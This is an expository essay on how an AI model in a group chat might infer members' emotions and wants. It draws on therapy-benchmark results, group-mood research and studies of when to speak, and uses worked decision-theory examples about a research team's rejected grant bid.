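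A group of n people has n states, n(n − 1) attitudes and one pattern. That gives 4 + 12 + 1 = 17 things to estimate for the team, and 101 for a group of ten. Most of these are attitudes, which people seldom state in a shared chat. The assistant may have no evidence of what Dana, after a month in the job, thinks of Chidi, and it should leave that entry blank rather than guess.

The pattern between two people can change what one person's behavior means. Suppose Ana keeps asking what everyone thinks of the decision, and Chidi's answers get shorter each time. Couple therapists call this pattern pursue-withdraw. One person presses for a response and the other retreats, which makes the first press harder. The pattern suggests that encouraging Chidi to say more would add to the pressure he is already avoiding, though an assistant that looked only at his behavior might think he needed encouragement.

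The supporter then decides whether to intervene (z = 1) or not (z = 0). If it intervenes, it chooses a set of people to support, A, and a strategy, a. Even in a team of four, A has 15 possible values, from a single member to the whole team.

### Effects on bystanders

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues describe how a reply changes the group. In slightly simplified notation, with G standing for all the attitudes together,

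(s, G) after the reply = F(s, G, A, a).

The left side includes everyone's state and attitudes, even if A contains only Ana. Comforting her in the group chat may therefore show the others that the assistant thinks she is upset, which she may have been trying to hide, and single her out as the person whose bid failed. It may also make the chat mournful, so that Chidi feels he has to join in, and make Dana's joke look callous, although nobody had minded it until then.

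The table gives invented values for how four possible messages would change each member's well-being.

| Message | Ana | Ben | Chidi | Dana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort Ana by name in the group | +2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Comfort Ana privately | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Tell the group how sad this is for everyone | +1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Post the funding deadlines for everyone | −1 | +3 | 0 | +1 | +3 |

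An assistant that looked only at Ana's column would have no reason to prefer the private message to the public one. The third message is the worst of the four because it attributes Ana's feeling to people who don't share it, even though it seems safer than singling anyone out.

Hu and colleagues also suggest what a supporter could aim for over a whole conversation:

maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗ × [U(s, G) − λ × maxᵢ d(sᵢ)].

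U is the well-being of the group, and d(sᵢ) is the distress of person i. The last term subtracts the distress of the most distressed person, weighted by λ. The sum runs over the segments t of the conversation, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later segments less weight. The paper proposes the formula for future systems and doesn't test it in its benchmark.

For a single message, the choice of λ can determine which option scores higher. Suppose Ana is the most distressed member, at 7 on some scale, and U is the total from the table. Private comfort lowers her distress to 5 and scores 2 − 5λ. The deadlines raise it to 8 and score 3 − 8λ, which is higher than private comfort's score only if λ is below one third. Data about the team cannot determine the right λ, because it depends on how much the group's gain should count against the distress of its unhappiest member.

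The formula has two weaknesses in a case like this one. It gives the most weight to whoever seems most distressed, so an assistant that wrongly took Chidi to be devastated would give him the attention he most wants to avoid. It also measures distress and well-being but not what people want, so relieving Ana's distress would count in a message's favor even if she had asked everyone to leave her alone.

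### When members want incompatible things

People's wishes sometimes conflict only because everyone shares one channel. If Ana wants sympathy and Ben wants deadlines, the assistant could satisfy both by messaging Ana privately and posting about planning an hour later. It doesn't have to decide whose wishes matter more, as long as the product lets it write to people separately and the group doesn't mind.

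Other wants depend on how the rest of the group responds. Ana may want all her colleagues to agree that the reviewers were fools. The assistant can't satisfy that want by agreeing with her, and it could get Chidi's agreement only by pressing him, when he wants to be left out of the discussion. A reasonable compromise is to leave room for Ben and Dana to complain with her, without mentioning that Chidi hasn't joined in.

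Members may also disagree about what the group should do. Ben wants to start another application today, while Ana can't bear to think about one for a week. If the next deadline is two months away, pointing that out may help, because nobody has to decide today. But if the deadline is on Friday, someone will be disappointed, and the team has its own ways of deciding what to do. An assistant that words its summary to favor the member it considers more upset is taking a side without telling anyone.

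A developer could have the assistant choose the message with the best total effect, or the one whose worst effect on any member is smallest. In the table, the first rule selects the deadlines and the second selects private comfort. The second rule is more cautious, but it gives every member nearly a veto, so in a large group the assistant would often stay silent. Both rules also depend on the assistant's estimates, which are least reliable for the people who say least.

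Family members also differ in power. Suppose a teenager fails an exam, and her father asks the family's assistant to get her to talk about it. He may have set up the account, and he writes most of the messages, so the assistant can infer his wants much more easily than hers. If it gives more weight to wants that are expressed more clearly, it will nearly always favor his.

### Ten models and 191 therapy clips

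Hu and colleagues collected 191 clips of couple and family therapy to test whether language models can infer people's states and relations. The clips total almost 18 hours of video and contain 7,079 labeled turns. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Kimi K2.5 and several versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, without training them on the task. None was a Claude or Gemini model, so the results don't cover every leading system of 2026.

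There were six tasks. In the first, a model saw the conversation up to some point and predicted whether the therapist should speak next. In the second, it chose the relation pattern from six options for couples or eight for families. In the third and fourth, it ranked the people the therapist might support and the strategies the therapist might use. In the last two, it described in words what a speaker felt and what that speaker thought of someone else in the room.

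| Task | Measure | Average of ten models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to intervene | F1 | 82.6% | 94.6% |
| Relation pattern | Accuracy | 40.5% | 45.6% |
| Whom to support | Recall | 64.3% | 71.0% |
| How to support them | Recall | 31.9% | 37.3% |
| Speaker's emotion | Score from 1 to 5 | 4.05 | 4.22 |
| Speaker's view of another person | Score from 1 to 5 | 3.58 | 4.08 |

F1 combines precision (P), the share of a model's predicted interventions that matched a real one, and recall (R), the share of real interventions that the model predicted. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Hu and colleagues tested the models on equal numbers of moments when the therapist spoke and moments when the clients continued, so a program that always predicted an intervention would have a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 66.7 percent.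 The weakest model, Qwen-Plus, reached 68.9 percent, only 2.2 points higher.

On average, the models chose the correct pattern from six or eight options 40.5 percent of the time. That is only about one point better than always choosing the most common label for each group, which would be right about 39.5 percent of the time. Pursue-withdraw makes up 38.7 percent of the labels for couples, and cooperative alliance makes up 41.9 percent for families. The comparison is a little harsh because the models weren't given these frequencies. They recognized pursue-withdraw in couples 77.4 percent of the time, but moments of transition between patterns only 2.2 percent of the time.

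For the two ranking tasks, recall means only how often the model ranked the correct answer first. Hu and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point for a correct answer in first place, a half for second, a third for third and nothing otherwise. It averaged 78.4 percent for whom to support and 45.0 percent for how to support them. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a random ordering would already average 61 percent in a clip with two partners, where the therapist can support one, the other or the couple.

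Models had more trouble choosing whom to support in families, where recall was 54.9 percent, than in couples, where it was 66.9 percent. Recall may be even lower in teams, which often have more members than either. In the strategy task, the models were given the right person in advance. If errors in the two tasks were independent, an average model would choose both the right person and the right strategy about 21 percent of the time (0.643 × 0.319).

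Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored how closely each written description matched the label. Four people repeated 200 of these comparisons and gave the same score in 159 of them. Models were better at describing a speaker's own emotion than the speaker's view of someone else, partly because people in therapy often address the therapist when they mean their partner, or sound angry when they are hurt. People can also be indirect in chats. Ana might write "some of us gave up our weekends for this" without naming anyone, but Ben may well know whom she means.

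Patterns in a conversation might also help predict what people will feel a few seconds later. *I Know How You Are Going to React* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a model that used ten seconds of dialogue to predict the emotion in the next utterance. It was right 95 percent of the time when choosing between excitement and sadness, and 73 percent of the time with four options. The study presents this as a step toward forecasting conflict in meetings. But the study's main data came from actors performing in pairs, and the model that turned the audio into numbers had already been trained on the same recordings. An actor who sounds sad now will probably still sound sad in ten seconds, so the result doesn't require any knowledge of how groups behave.

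### What the benchmark counts as correct

Most of the clips come from the television series *Couples Therapy*, which condenses six months of weekly sessions, according to the magazine VQR. Jezebel reports that the therapist, Orna Guralnik, works with the directors and editors to highlight the important moments. An editor may therefore have cut a long silence before the therapist spoke, or twenty minutes in which she said nothing. Either cut would affect the first task, where the correct answer depends on who speaks next.

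The drafting process may also have biased the labels. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them from the video and subtitles, and three annotators with PhD-level training checked and corrected the drafts. This takes much less work than labeling from scratch, but annotators who see a plausible draft may accept it even when they would have written something else. A draft could sway them, for example, on whether Ana's remark about weekends expresses "resentment toward Ben" or "pride in her own effort." Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are subjective and suggest using more annotators in future.

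A more basic limitation of the strategy task is that the correct answer is whatever the therapist did, as the annotators classified it. Another therapist might have done something different with equal success, and nobody asked the couple what they would have liked. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with one therapist's choices, which may have been good for the couple even if they didn't want them. For example, a therapist may deliberately frustrate a client who wants her to take his side.

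Therapists also have permission to do things that a chat assistant doesn't. One of their strategies is counterbalancing, which means bringing a less-heard person back into the conversation. This is often fair in therapy, because both partners came to talk. In the team, a message such as "Chidi, we haven't heard from you yet" could put pressure on someone who hadn't chosen to talk. Safeguarding, which means protecting someone from being shamed or overwhelmed, is more useful to an assistant, because it can often do this by leaving a name out of a message.

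The clips average 3.1 speakers, including the therapist. Most have two people and a professional, so they rarely show people forming alliances or acting in front of an audience, as four colleagues might. The scores suggest only that these models were better at detecting that a moment was emotional than at inferring what was happening between people. Inferring relations is probably no easier for them in a text chat, which has no faces or voices and has long gaps between messages.

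### Contagion and the average mood

The states in the formula also influence one another directly, because people pick up moods from those around them. Psychologists call this emotional contagion. It is hard to demonstrate in ordinary teams, where moods may converge only because everyone has heard the same bad news. In *The Ripple Effect*, Barsade (2002) pointed out that earlier studies had shown group moods converging but had not shown why.

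She therefore introduced a mood on purpose. Business students played managers who had to divide a fixed bonus pool among their employees, each arguing for a different candidate. Wharton Magazine's *When Feelings Go to Work* describes how one participant in each group was really a drama student named Rick, who had learned to act out different moods. He conveyed a pleasant or unpleasant mood with either high or low energy, and asked for the same thing in all four conditions.

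In Barsade's experiment, a trained actor performed a mood face to face for groups of people who had just met. The other participants' moods shifted toward his, according to both their own reports and ratings by outside observers. *The Ripple Effect* reports that unpleasant and high-energy moods spread no more strongly than pleasant and low-energy ones, though Barsade had expected them to. Groups that caught a pleasant mood cooperated more and had less conflict. The experiment shows that one person can change a group's mood, at least in this setting. Text carries fewer emotional cues, but a large and disputed experiment on Facebook suggested that moods can spread through posts as well.

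In a toy model of how this could affect the team, each member's mood after an hour of discussion is 70 percent their own earlier mood and 30 percent the average mood of the other three. The starting moods of Ana, Ben and Chidi are their prediction errors after the refusal, and Dana's is 0.

| Member | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −7 | −4.9 |
| Ben | −2 | −1.9 |
| Chidi | +2 | +0.5 |
| Dana | 0 | −0.7 |
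| Average | −1.75 | −1.75 |

The discussion has helped Ana considerably and left Chidi and Dana somewhat worse off, but the average hasn't moved. An assistant that tracked only "team mood" would conclude that nothing had happened. The average is also a poor guide to individuals, because it corresponds to mild disappointment, which is true of Ben but not of Ana or Chidi.

The toy model is too simple because it leaves out how people catch the moods that others show. If Chidi is relieved but pretends to be disappointed, he can still lower Dana's mood. If the assistant presses him to show grief, it could cause distress in people who had none.

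Observers also tend to overestimate how emotional a group is. In *The Crowd-Emotion-Amplification Effect* (2021), Amit Goldenberg and colleagues briefly showed people arrays of faces and asked them to judge the average emotion. Their estimates were more extreme than the true average. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because people looked more at the faces with strong expressions, which gave those faces too much influence on the estimate.

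Message counts can bias an assistant's estimate of a group's mood, much as looking mostly at the saddest face can bias a person's. Suppose the chat contains twelve messages from Ana at −7, two from Ben at −2, one from Dana at 0 and none from Chidi. The average over messages is −5.9, more than three times as negative as the average over people. A language model summarizing the chat could easily report that the team is devastated. If it posts that summary, the members may believe it, and Ben may start to wonder whether he should be more upset than he is.

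Making one estimate per person before combining them keeps Ana from counting for more because she sent twelve messages. The assistant still has no basis for estimating how Chidi feels, since Chidi sent none. It can accurately report that one member is very disappointed, two seem less affected, and it doesn't know about the fourth.

### How connected members feel to one another

Attitudes between members are hard to label from outside, but researchers can ask the members. *Multimodality in Group Communication Research* (2024) recommends checking recordings of groups against participants' questionnaires, and warns that relying on machines alone can be limiting or even harmful. In one of its examples, researchers can identify a small group's leader by asking members whom they see as leading, and then study how that person behaved.

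Researchers at the University of Southern California and the University of Kansas studied connection in 18 online support groups, where 96 participants in total talked about stress and anxiety. Joo (2025), in *Modeling Social Dynamics in Human Interaction*, explains that each participant rated how connected they felt with every other member of their group. These ratings are close to the gᵢⱼ of the formula, and they come from the only people who could know how connected they felt. If everyone answered, the study collected more than 400 ratings.

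The researchers then trained models to predict the ratings from faces, voices and words. *Study measures behavioral markers of alliance in support groups* (University of Kansas) reports that speakers felt closer to listeners who nodded more, raised their eyebrows more and frowned less. The connection also tended to be stronger when speakers varied their pitch more and nodded more often. People may nod because they already like someone, so the study can't show that nodding creates a bond. An assistant in a text chat sees none of these cues. It might look at who answers whom and how fast, since the survey *Group Dynamics* (2023) lists turn-taking and speaking time among the signs of relations in groups. But someone who answers Ana within seconds may be her friend or may report to her at work.

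There is less research on small groups than on pairs. *Validation of a Multi-level Self-Report Rapport Scale* (Reverdy, Silem and Cassell, 2026) makes this point about rapport, which is a sense of mutual connection and harmony. The benefits of rapport are well established for two people.

### Robots in the group

In the support groups, a cartoon-like robot on the screen introduced the topics and invited each person to speak. A human operator controlled it. *Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups* (Dust, Soleymani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what appear to be the same 18 sessions. It reports that the researchers told participants in nine sessions that a person was operating the robot. In the other nine, they said that it was autonomous, and corrected this afterwards.

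Dust and colleagues measured how closely a speaker's and a listener's head movements matched in three-second windows, allowing for a delay between them. They counted a match only if it was stronger than almost all matches between shuffled versions of the same movements. Participants whose movements matched more strongly reported slightly less negative emotion after the session, controlling for how they had felt before it. Speakers who tended to follow their listeners' movements rather than lead them reported more negative emotion and more anxiety.

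Participants who thought a person was operating the robot ended the session about 0.2 standard deviations more anxious than those who thought it was autonomous, and their movements matched less. Dust and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to one another when they consider the facilitator less human or less competent. With only nine sessions in each condition, a few unusual groups could have produced much of the difference. The study also had no groups with a visible human facilitator or with no facilitator at all, so it can't show whether the robot improved the conversation. The difference does give developers a reason to consider how they introduce an assistant, since the same behavior may affect a group differently depending on who or what members believe is controlling it.

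In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (2020), Margaret Traeger and colleagues had 51 groups of three people play a cooperative game with a robot. In some groups, the robot made vulnerable remarks between rounds, such as admitting a mistake, but didn't direct anyone to speak. People in these groups talked substantially more with one another, and shared the talking somewhat more equally, than people whose robot made neutral remarks or none.

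*Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (Malte Jung, Nikolas Martelaro and Pamela Hinds, 2015) describes an experiment with 57 teams in which an actor attacked either a teammate personally or the teammate's work. In half of the teams, a robot then tried to repair the damage. The researchers expected this to help, but after a personal attack it made people more aware of the conflict, which they would otherwise have tended to play down. That can be useful when a conflict needs attention. But if Ana snaps at Ben and both would rather forget it, an assistant that tries to make peace will make that harder.

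### Several AI supporters for one person

Groups can also contain more than one AI system. *From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several AI supporters help a person more than one does. Participants described something that had made them angry and something that had frightened them, and discussed each for at least five rounds with agents running on GPT-4o. They then rated how much the support had helped on a scale from 1 to 7.

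In the first experiment, with 140 people in the analysis, two agents received an average score of 5.39 and a single agent 4.83 (p = 0.006). Participants also felt more connected to the pair, and this sense of connection statistically accounted for much of the difference. The second experiment compared groups of two, three and four agents, which scored 4.91, 5.33 and 4.92, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

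The third experiment varied the kind of support two agents gave. Pairs with one comforting agent and one advising agent scored 5.01 or 4.90, depending on which agent had which role. Two comforting agents scored 4.59, two advising agents scored 4.30, and two agents without assigned roles scored 4.82. Hu, Xue and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis that the mix matters, although the p-value was 0.087, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

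The evidence for the pair's advantage is weaker than the first experiment suggests. Two agents with the same basic instructions scored 5.39, 4.91 and 4.82 in the three experiments, and the last score is almost the same as the single agent's in the first experiment. Different people took part each time, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is large enough that a replication with a single-agent group would be useful. Most participants also contributed two conversations, and the main analysis appears to have treated these as independent, which tends to make p-values too small. The two agents also sent two messages per round, so people may have liked getting more text.

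These experiments reverse the team's situation, in which one AI system writes to several people. Adding a second assistant to comfort Ana would double the number of assistant messages Chidi sees. Ana may also have little use for a second assistant, because she already has several supporters in the group. If Ben tells her that the bid was good and Dana offers to buy her a coffee, she has had comfort and company from people who know her before the assistant's kind message arrives.

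## Choosing whether to respond, ask or stay silent

Even if Ben and Dana have already been kind to Ana, she may still want someone to listen, or she may have had enough attention for one day. The assistant has to act without knowing which. It can compare its options as in the earlier choice between comfort and advice, with silence as a third option. The payoffs are again invented, and "listen" means a short private message inviting her to talk.

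| Act | Wants to be listened to (0.60) | Wants advice (0.25) | Wants to be left alone (0.15) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | +4 | +1 | −2 | 2.35 |
| Advise | −3 | +5 | −4 | −1.15 |
| Stay silent | −1 | −1 | +2 | −0.55 |

Listening is the best of the three, but the assistant could also ask her privately what she would like. If she answers truthfully, it can then pick the best act in each case, which is worth

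0.60 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 2 = 3.95.

Suppose the question subtracts 0.5 because Ana has to stop and deal with it. Asking is then worth 3.45, well above 2.35. A perfect answer can add at most 3.95 − 2.35 = 1.60, so asking is better as long as the interruption subtracts less than that.

Ana may also reply "I'm fine", which tells the assistant little. If she does so with probability q, whatever she wants, the assistant falls back on listening and asking is worth

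(1 − q) × 3.95 + q × 2.35 − 0.5.

This is still above 2.35 if q is below about 0.69. People who want to be left alone probably say "I'm fine" more often than others. If Ana would say it 80 percent of the time when she wanted to be left alone and 30 percent of the time otherwise, hearing it raises the probability that she wants to be left alone from 0.15 to 0.32. With these payoffs, silence is the best choice only when that probability is above about 0.51.

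The answer is also less useful when the assistant already has good evidence. If Ana has written that she needs to rant for ten minutes, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A perfect answer would add only 0.40, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the assistant should just listen.

### The same question in front of the group

If the assistant asks Ana in the team's chat, her colleagues learn that it thinks she is upset, and she has to answer while they watch, so we raise the assumed penalty for asking to 1.5. Even if she always told the truth, asking would be worth 2.45, barely more than listening privately without asking. If the audience also makes her say "I'm fine" 60 percent of the time, the value falls to 1.49, and the assistant should not ask.

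She might also give a false answer. Suppose half the time when she wants to be listened to, she asks for advice instead because it looks more professional. An assistant that believed her would average 1.85 before subtracting any penalty for asking, which is worse than not asking. But an assistant that knew how often this happened would keep listening even after she asked for advice, and would average 2.95. Her public answer still contains information, but the assistant has to allow for the audience's influence on it, as it does with Chidi's "gutted".

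### Imagining and asking

To avoid the drawbacks of asking a question, the assistant could reason harder about what it is like to be Ana. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested this strategy in people across 25 experiments. Some participants were told to imagine themselves in another person's place, while a control group was not. Both groups then judged things like emotions in photographs, fake smiles, lies or a partner's preferences. In a separate survey of 336 people, 68 percent expected the imagining group to be more accurate.

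Across all the experiments, imagining another person's perspective made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. The drop was rarely significant in any single experiment, so the safer conclusion is that imagining didn't help. It did make people less likely to assume that others think as they do, but what they assumed instead was no more accurate.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. One partner in each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, predicted how much the other would agree with 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

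| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 1.46 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 |

Asking made predictions more accurate, as expected, since people asked the same questions they were about to be tested on. Surprisingly, the people who asked were no more confident than the other groups. Predictors overall thought they had got about 14 statements exactly right when they had got about 6. A helper who asks only when they feel unsure will therefore ask too rarely.

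The experiment supports asking Ana only indirectly, because it tested how well people predict opinions, not how well language models predict what someone wants after bad news. Still, Ana's answer would give a model new facts about her, which telling it to imagine being Ana would not. Predictors also improved only on the statements they had discussed. The researchers had chosen unrelated statements, and wants may be more connected, but Ana's answer this afternoon could still be a poor guide to what she wants next week.

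If the assistant can't ask, it may do better to learn more about the event. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed someone's emotional reactions to a series of images much more accurately when they saw the images than when they watched the person's face. In the team's case, the equivalent would be reading the reviewers' comments. *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on how people infer mental states, likewise suggests that the most widely effective way to be accurate is to get the other person's perspective instead of inferring it.

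### The case against asking

When the assistant asks Ana a question at a bad moment, she has to work out what she wants, put it into words and perhaps worry about seeming rude. If it asks all four members after every setback, they will soon mute it. It can instead ask only when the answer would change what it does, and make its questions easy to answer or ignore: "Talk about it, go through the comments, or leave it for today? No need to reply."

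Ana may not know what she wants. Eyal and colleagues accept that people sometimes don't know their own minds or don't tell the truth. They say self-reports are less reliable when people explain their own mental processes, but reports of conscious beliefs, emotions and attitudes are still the best predictors of behavior. So "Would you like some company at lunch?" is a better question than "Why has this upset you so much?" If she can't answer, the assistant can start by listening, which is easy to stop, and switch to the budget if she asks about it.

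Support can also lose value when someone has to request it, as in the research on Asian Americans who benefited more from support they hadn't asked for. If asking first takes one point off the value of both comfort and advice, asking is worth 2.60, still slightly better than listening straight away. If it takes off two points, asking is worth 1.75 and the assistant should listen without asking. The assistant could also offer help that Ana can take without having to say she needs it, such as putting the reviewers' comments in one document and telling her where it is.

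### Waiting for a better moment

"Stay silent" in the table means saying nothing all day. Waiting an hour is a different choice, because Ana may reveal what she wants in the meantime. If there is a 50 percent chance that she does, and the delay reduces the value by 0.3, the expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 3.95 + 0.5 × 2.35 − 0.3 = 2.85. This is better than listening now but worse than asking her privately and getting a true answer.

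Language models seem to be poor at this kind of waiting. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that an AI system could usefully have contributed. For each message, they marked the best moment and the acceptable period for posting it, or said that it should not be posted at all. The researchers then had 15 models choose when to post the same messages.

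| Who chose the moment | Matched a participant's best moment | Fell within a participant's acceptable period |
|---|---|---|
| Models that saw the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models deciding as it unfolded | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Outsiders deciding as it unfolded | 23.7% | 53.7% |

When models decided live, 46.4 percent of their choices came before anyone's acceptable period had begun, and only 1.0 percent came after everyone's period had ended. In the reasoning the researchers could inspect, 92.8 percent of the justifications for posting were that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. The models explicitly considered waiting for a later point in only 0.14 percent of the justifications.

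The test's design probably accounts for some of this. After each turn, a model output yes or no, and its first yes was final. With a 5 percent chance of a mistaken yes at each turn, it would have a 72 percent chance of posting too early within 25 turns, about half the length of a typical conversation in the study. Outsiders working under the same rule were also too early, 39.7 percent of the time. A developer could reduce such mistakes by having the assistant draft a message, hold it for a while and check whether it is still needed.

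Only 4 percent of the judgments were that a message should not appear, because the messages were factual and written to be useful. The study is therefore better evidence about when to post than about whether to post. The best time to offer condolences is probably different from the best time to post hotel prices. A kind word can come soon after the refusal, but Ana may prefer to wait until the next morning for the reviewers' comments.

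Other systems make the opposite mistake and stay silent when they should speak. *Speak for Me* (2026) found this to be the main failure of AI delegates that stand in for an absent person in a meeting. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to speak or stay silent using examples from about 16,000 artificial group conversations. After ordinary training, the models missed half of the moments when they should have spoken. Further training with different penalties for interrupting and for missing a chance to speak cut this to about one in five.

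Those penalties serve the same purpose as the payoffs in Ana's table, and someone has to choose them. Nama and colleagues also instructed the model that wrote the conversations to have the assistant speak one to three times in each, and the assistant stayed silent throughout only 2.8 percent of them. Its reasons for speaking were all informational, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. An assistant trained on these conversations would rarely see a group that was better off without it. The therapy test by Hu and colleagues didn't cover waiting either, because its only question was whether the therapist should speak immediately.

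Text chats make timing harder in one respect. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) points out that nobody can listen for the end of a turn, because each message is complete when it appears. The assistant therefore has to keep deciding whether to contribute. In an approach called Inner Thoughts, an agent continuously generates private thoughts during the conversation and rates how strongly each one deserves to be said. *Time to Talk* (2025) introduced an agent for the party game Mafia with separate parts for deciding when to speak and what to write. Afterwards, 59.6 percent of the human players correctly identified it as the AI player, which suggests that its timing was fairly human. But Ana wouldn't necessarily want an assistant to time its messages like someone trying to blend in at a game.

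### Group or private channel

Writing to Ana privately avoids singling her out, but it hides her needs from people who could meet them. If she tells only the assistant that she would like company at lunch, Ben won't know to offer, so the assistant could suggest that she ask him.

WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* reports that everyone in a chat can see the question and answer when a member mentions Meta AI, but only the user can see a Side Chat. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* reports that Meta described Side Chat as help "without disrupting the main conversation". Chidi could use such a feature to ask privately how to answer Ana, but he would have to write first. The private question in Ana's example also requires a product that lets the assistant contact her unprompted.

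### How current assistants decide when to speak

The simplest rule is for the assistant to speak only when someone calls on it. WhatsApp's Help Center, as quoted by the fact-checking site Factly, says Meta can access only the messages that mention Meta AI or that people deliberately share with it. This rule prevents unwanted condolences, but it also keeps the assistant from noticing that anyone is upset.

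OpenAI took a less restrictive approach in its group chats, which it is now retiring. ChatGPT responded when a member mentioned it, and otherwise decided for itself whether to respond. It could also react with an emoji, a middle option between replying and staying silent. Members could give it separate instructions for each group. At the launch, Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted that most users so far preferred to talk to AI one-on-one.

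Anthropic gives more detailed rules for Claude Tag, its assistant for Slack workspaces. According to *When Claude responds*, Claude always replies when mentioned and may reply to other messages if it judges that a reply is warranted. *Getting started* adds that once someone has mentioned Claude in a thread, it follows the thread and may reply again without another mention. Members can tell it to respond only when mentioned.

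An earlier version of Claude Tag used a classifier that read messages one at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* explains that this missed cases where one engineer had a theory and another had the evidence for it, because neither message was meant for Claude. Claude now considers the wider channel and chooses whether to reply inline, start work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way or say nothing. Context across messages also matters for feelings, as with Chidi's increasingly short answers to Ana.

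These rules suit work better than comforting people. Claude should reply inline when the answer is short, verifiable and new to the channel, but "I'm sorry about the bid" is only short. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* also describes an optional "ambient" mode in which Claude offers updates unprompted and follows up on unresolved threads or tasks that have gone quiet. That is useful for a forgotten invoice, but an assistant that applied the same rule to an unanswered "how is everyone feeling?" would end up pressing Chidi for a reply.

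Wabi, a messaging app with a shared AI assistant, goes further. It opened to the public on October 19, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*, 2026). *AI进不了相亲相爱一家人，怎么办？* (字母榜, 2026) describes the assistant as a permanent member of each group that acts without being mentioned, for example by producing a restaurant poll when people discuss where to eat. By contrast, users can't add WeChat's own assistant to a group and have to open it from a menu. An unwanted poll is easy to ignore, but it would be riskier for the assistant to respond to people's feelings unprompted.

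### Handing over to a person

Sometimes the assistant can help most by letting someone else give support. It can't have lunch with Ana, and it hasn't spent two years on the bid with her. If Ben is already talking to her, it should stay out of the conversation. If nobody is, it can ask her privately whether she would like to talk to someone and, if so, whom. It shouldn't choose Ben for her and tell him that she is struggling, because she may not want him to know.

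The main exception is danger. If Ana writes that she doesn't want to live, describes a plan to hurt herself or someone else, or says that someone is hurting her, her wish to be left alone is no longer enough reason to stay silent, because the possible loss is so large. Suppose a private check-in is 6 points worse than silence if she is safe and only wants to be left alone, but averts a loss of 1,000 points if she is in danger. Checking in is then worthwhile once the probability of danger passes about 0.6 percent.

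Telling another person without her agreement is more serious. If it does 60 points of harm when she is safe, the threshold rises to about 6 percent. Both thresholds apply if the step always works, and they roughly double if it works only half the time. An assistant that told someone at 6 percent would be wrong about 94 times in 100. That is a reason to begin with a direct private question where there is time for one, and to give her the details of a crisis line or the emergency services. If someone is in immediate danger, the assistant shouldn't delay getting help to ask what kind of support she wants.

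If the assistant does tell someone, it should tell one suitable person rather than the group, pass on what Ana wrote rather than a diagnosis, and let her know unless that would put someone at risk. Developers need to choose that person in advance. In a team, the obvious choice might be a manager, but the manager could be part of the problem. In a family, a teenager who is afraid of her father needs someone other than him, even if he set up the account. The assistant also has to check that someone has responded, because the colleague it messaged may be asleep.

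Language models can miss signs of danger, as MindTailor did with some explicit posts about a crisis, and they can overestimate distress, as PAIR did. Checking for danger separately would help, because a wrong guess about whether Ana wants comfort or advice then wouldn't affect whether anyone checks that she is safe.

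## Checking whether the predictions are right

To measure how often the assistant correctly predicts what team members want, a developer needs a correct answer to compare each prediction with. That answer could come from the person concerned, someone close to them, a trained observer or another language model. These sources often disagree, so the assistant's score depends heavily on which one the developer picks.

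### Whose answer counts as correct

The natural way to check a prediction about what Ana felt and wanted is to compare it with her own report, because only she has direct access to those feelings and wants. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds and Prosocial Outcomes* argues that researchers can check a judgment of someone's personality against what acquaintances say, but that the standard for thoughts and feelings more or less has to come from the person who has them. Ana's report may still be inaccurate if she hides her feelings or is unsure of them.

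Ana's answer can also depend on when she gives it. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares two collections of recorded English speech. In one, people rated their feelings immediately after a monologue. In the other, people acted out conversations and rated their feelings after watching the recordings. On the concordance scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between observers' and speakers' ratings of valence was 0.30 in the first collection and 0.78 in the second. For arousal, it was −0.04 and 0.56. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing probably explains the difference, though the acting may have contributed. Someone who watches a recording of herself sees roughly what an observer sees. If Ana reports on Friday how she felt on Tuesday, her answer may be closer to her colleagues' impressions but less accurate than one she gave on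 Tuesday.

Ben could answer for Ana, since he knows how much work she put into the bid. But even long-term partners often guessed each other's opinions wrongly in the experiment by Eyal and colleagues. Ben also wants to start the next application, so he has a motive to believe Ana is ready to move on.

Trained observers apply the same definitions to every case, which makes their labels consistent. But they see only the transcript, so they can all be wrong about Chidi in the same way. A language model can label thousands of chats cheaply, but it may share the errors of the system it is checking. If both wrongly infer that Chidi wanted the grant, the system's wrong prediction will count as correct.

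The developer has to ask Ana again a month later to find out what helped her, because none of these sources can show that on the day.

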